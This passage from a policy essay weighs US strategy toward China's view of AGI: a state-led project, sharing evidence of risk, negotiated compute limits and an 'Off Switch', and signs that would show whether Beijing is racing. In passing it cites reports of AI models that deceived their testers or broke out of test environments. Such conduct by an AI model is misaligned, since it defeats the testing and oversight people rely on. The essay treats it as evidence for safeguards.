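**A state-led AGI project** depends most on how well Beijing understands frontier AI. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), the project would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep its technology from terrorists, avoid war, avoid building AI that escapes control, and turn its lead in AI into a decisive advantage. The paper rates the project's risks of war, loss of control and permanent bad government as high. Barnett and Scher work for MIRI and favor an international halt, so it isn't surprising that a halt comes out best in their comparison. Still, most of the requirements they list would be difficult to meet even if Beijing paid no attention to frontier AI.

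The last item is in doubt even if Beijing is racing. Sheehan told Thompson that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to race whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. But he doubted that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, and said that nuclear security specialists find this hard to believe. Treasury Secretary Bessent takes the opposite view, that a China with superintelligence could disable American cyber and nuclear forces. If Sheehan is right, Washington could win the race without gaining the decisive advantage that the project was meant to secure.

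**Sharing risk evidence** makes sense under all four hypotheses, as long as Washington chooses the evidence carefully. Reports of models that deceived their testers or broke out of test environments give any government a reason to improve safeguards, and reveal little about how to build a stronger model. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research are riskier to share, because an ambitious government might see them as a reason to pursue that speedup. The hardest case is a leadership that is underinformed about both, but much of the frightening material is already public and some has appeared on Chinese state television, so sharing more would probably add little to the danger of alerting Beijing to AI's potential. Chinese officials have accused foreigners of fabricating test reports, so Washington should send experiments that Chinese laboratories can repeat.

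**Negotiated limits** are attractive under every hypothesis, but for different reasons, and the reasons affect how long an agreement would last. Leaders who know they are behind might welcome a freeze. Leaders who doubt AGI might agree to give up the largest training runs for little in return, while refusing anything that slowed AI in factories and hospitals. But a new model could change their minds, and an underinformed leadership could change its mind even faster. A treaty therefore has to keep working after Beijing's beliefs change, so it needs inspectors who can count chips and detect large training runs.

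Preparing for such limits is a better bet than pursuing any particular treaty. Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, built before anyone has decided to use them. Washington could develop ways to monitor computing power without first knowing what Xi thinks, and would need them under all four hypotheses. It would also have to accept inspection of American data centers, which may be politically harder.

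### The self-defeating project

The main strategic objection to a state-led US project is that it could prompt China to become a serious rival in AGI. When one visitor asked people in China what might make Beijing take AGI seriously, most had no idea, but one suggested that a high-profile project run by the US government would do it fastest, especially if its stated goal was American dominance. Chinese leaders can dismiss an executive's prediction of AGI as a sales pitch, but Chinese analysts would be right to take a government more seriously when it spends its own money and reorganizes its laboratories to pursue AGI.

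A little arithmetic shows how far this depends on Beijing's current beliefs. Suppose that *p* is the chance that China is already racing and *q* is the chance that an American project would make it race if it wasn't. With the project, the chance of a Chinese race is *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*. If *q* is 50 percent, again just for illustration, the results are:

| Chance that China is already racing | Chance after a US project |
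|---|---|
| 7% | 54% |
| 18% | 59% |
| 90% | 95% |

The first two figures for *p* come from the worked example. An analyst who started with a 50% chance that China was racing, and then updated on the evidence, would still expect the project to more than triple the danger. Only an analyst who was nearly certain that China is racing could treat the provocation as unimportant.

Supporters of a project can reply that *q* is much lower than that. American companies already publicly spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and their executives say openly that they are building AGI. If this hasn't persuaded Beijing, a government label might not either. Even if Beijing suddenly changed its mind, it couldn't do much without enough chips. A government project could also guard its model weights better than private companies do, making it harder for China to catch up by stealing them.

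The first part of the reply is strongest if Chinese leaders are informed but disagree, because leaders who have weighed the spending and remain unconvinced may stay that way. It is weaker if they are underinformed, since they may not have understood what the spending was for. The point about chips assumes that the controls hold. A project without much stricter controls would be the worst combination, because Beijing would want the chips it now turns away and could still buy some of them. Washington can guard against theft by tightening security at the laboratories without announcing a race. The objection therefore seems stronger than the reply, but it weakens quickly as evidence of a Chinese race accumulates.

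### Signs that would separate the hypotheses

Heuer's last step asks analysts to write down in advance what would change their minds, so that they can't explain it away afterward. He also suggested noting how easily each item could be faked. Both are useful for Beijing:

| Sign | What it would favor | How easily Beijing could stage it |
|---|---|---|
| The state pools chips from telecom companies and local governments in a few giant clusters | Racing | With difficulty, since other users would lose the chips |
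| A few laboratories may import the best available American chips while everyone else must buy Chinese | Racing | With difficulty |
| Giant clusters appear as soon as chips become plentiful | Held back until then | With difficulty |
| Leading laboratories stop publishing weights and papers, and more of their staff lose the freedom to travel | Racing or hiding | Fairly easily |
| A Politburo summary or national plan gives a date for AGI | Racing | Easily |
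| An internal or official text describes the newest models accurately and explains why their effects will be slow | Informed disagreement | Only with real knowledge of the models |
| Policy changes sharply within months of one briefing, demonstration or accident | Underinformed until then | With difficulty |

The sixth sign deserves more attention than it gets, because budgets and chips don't distinguish informed disagreement from ignorance. If an analyst thought such a text ten times as likely from informed leaders as from underinformed ones, the odds favoring informed leaders in the equal-priors example would rise from 2:1 to 20:1. A text by a scientist or a ministry institute would count for much less than one from the Politburo's own staff, because it would show only that someone in the system had the knowledge.

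Secrecy around laboratories is an ambiguous sign, because companies have commercial reasons for it and officials may only want to keep talented staff in China. It would also hide some of the other signs, so American analysts might lose sight of the laboratories when they most needed to watch them.

A missing sign is informative only if the analyst has said when it should appear. An analyst who thinks the chip shortage is keeping Beijing from building giant clusters should name the level of domestic chip production at which those clusters should follow. If production reaches that level and the chips again go to hundreds of small data centers, the shortage was not holding Beijing back. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s, so analysts should review their list of expected signs every few months, alongside the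 likelihoods they first assigned.
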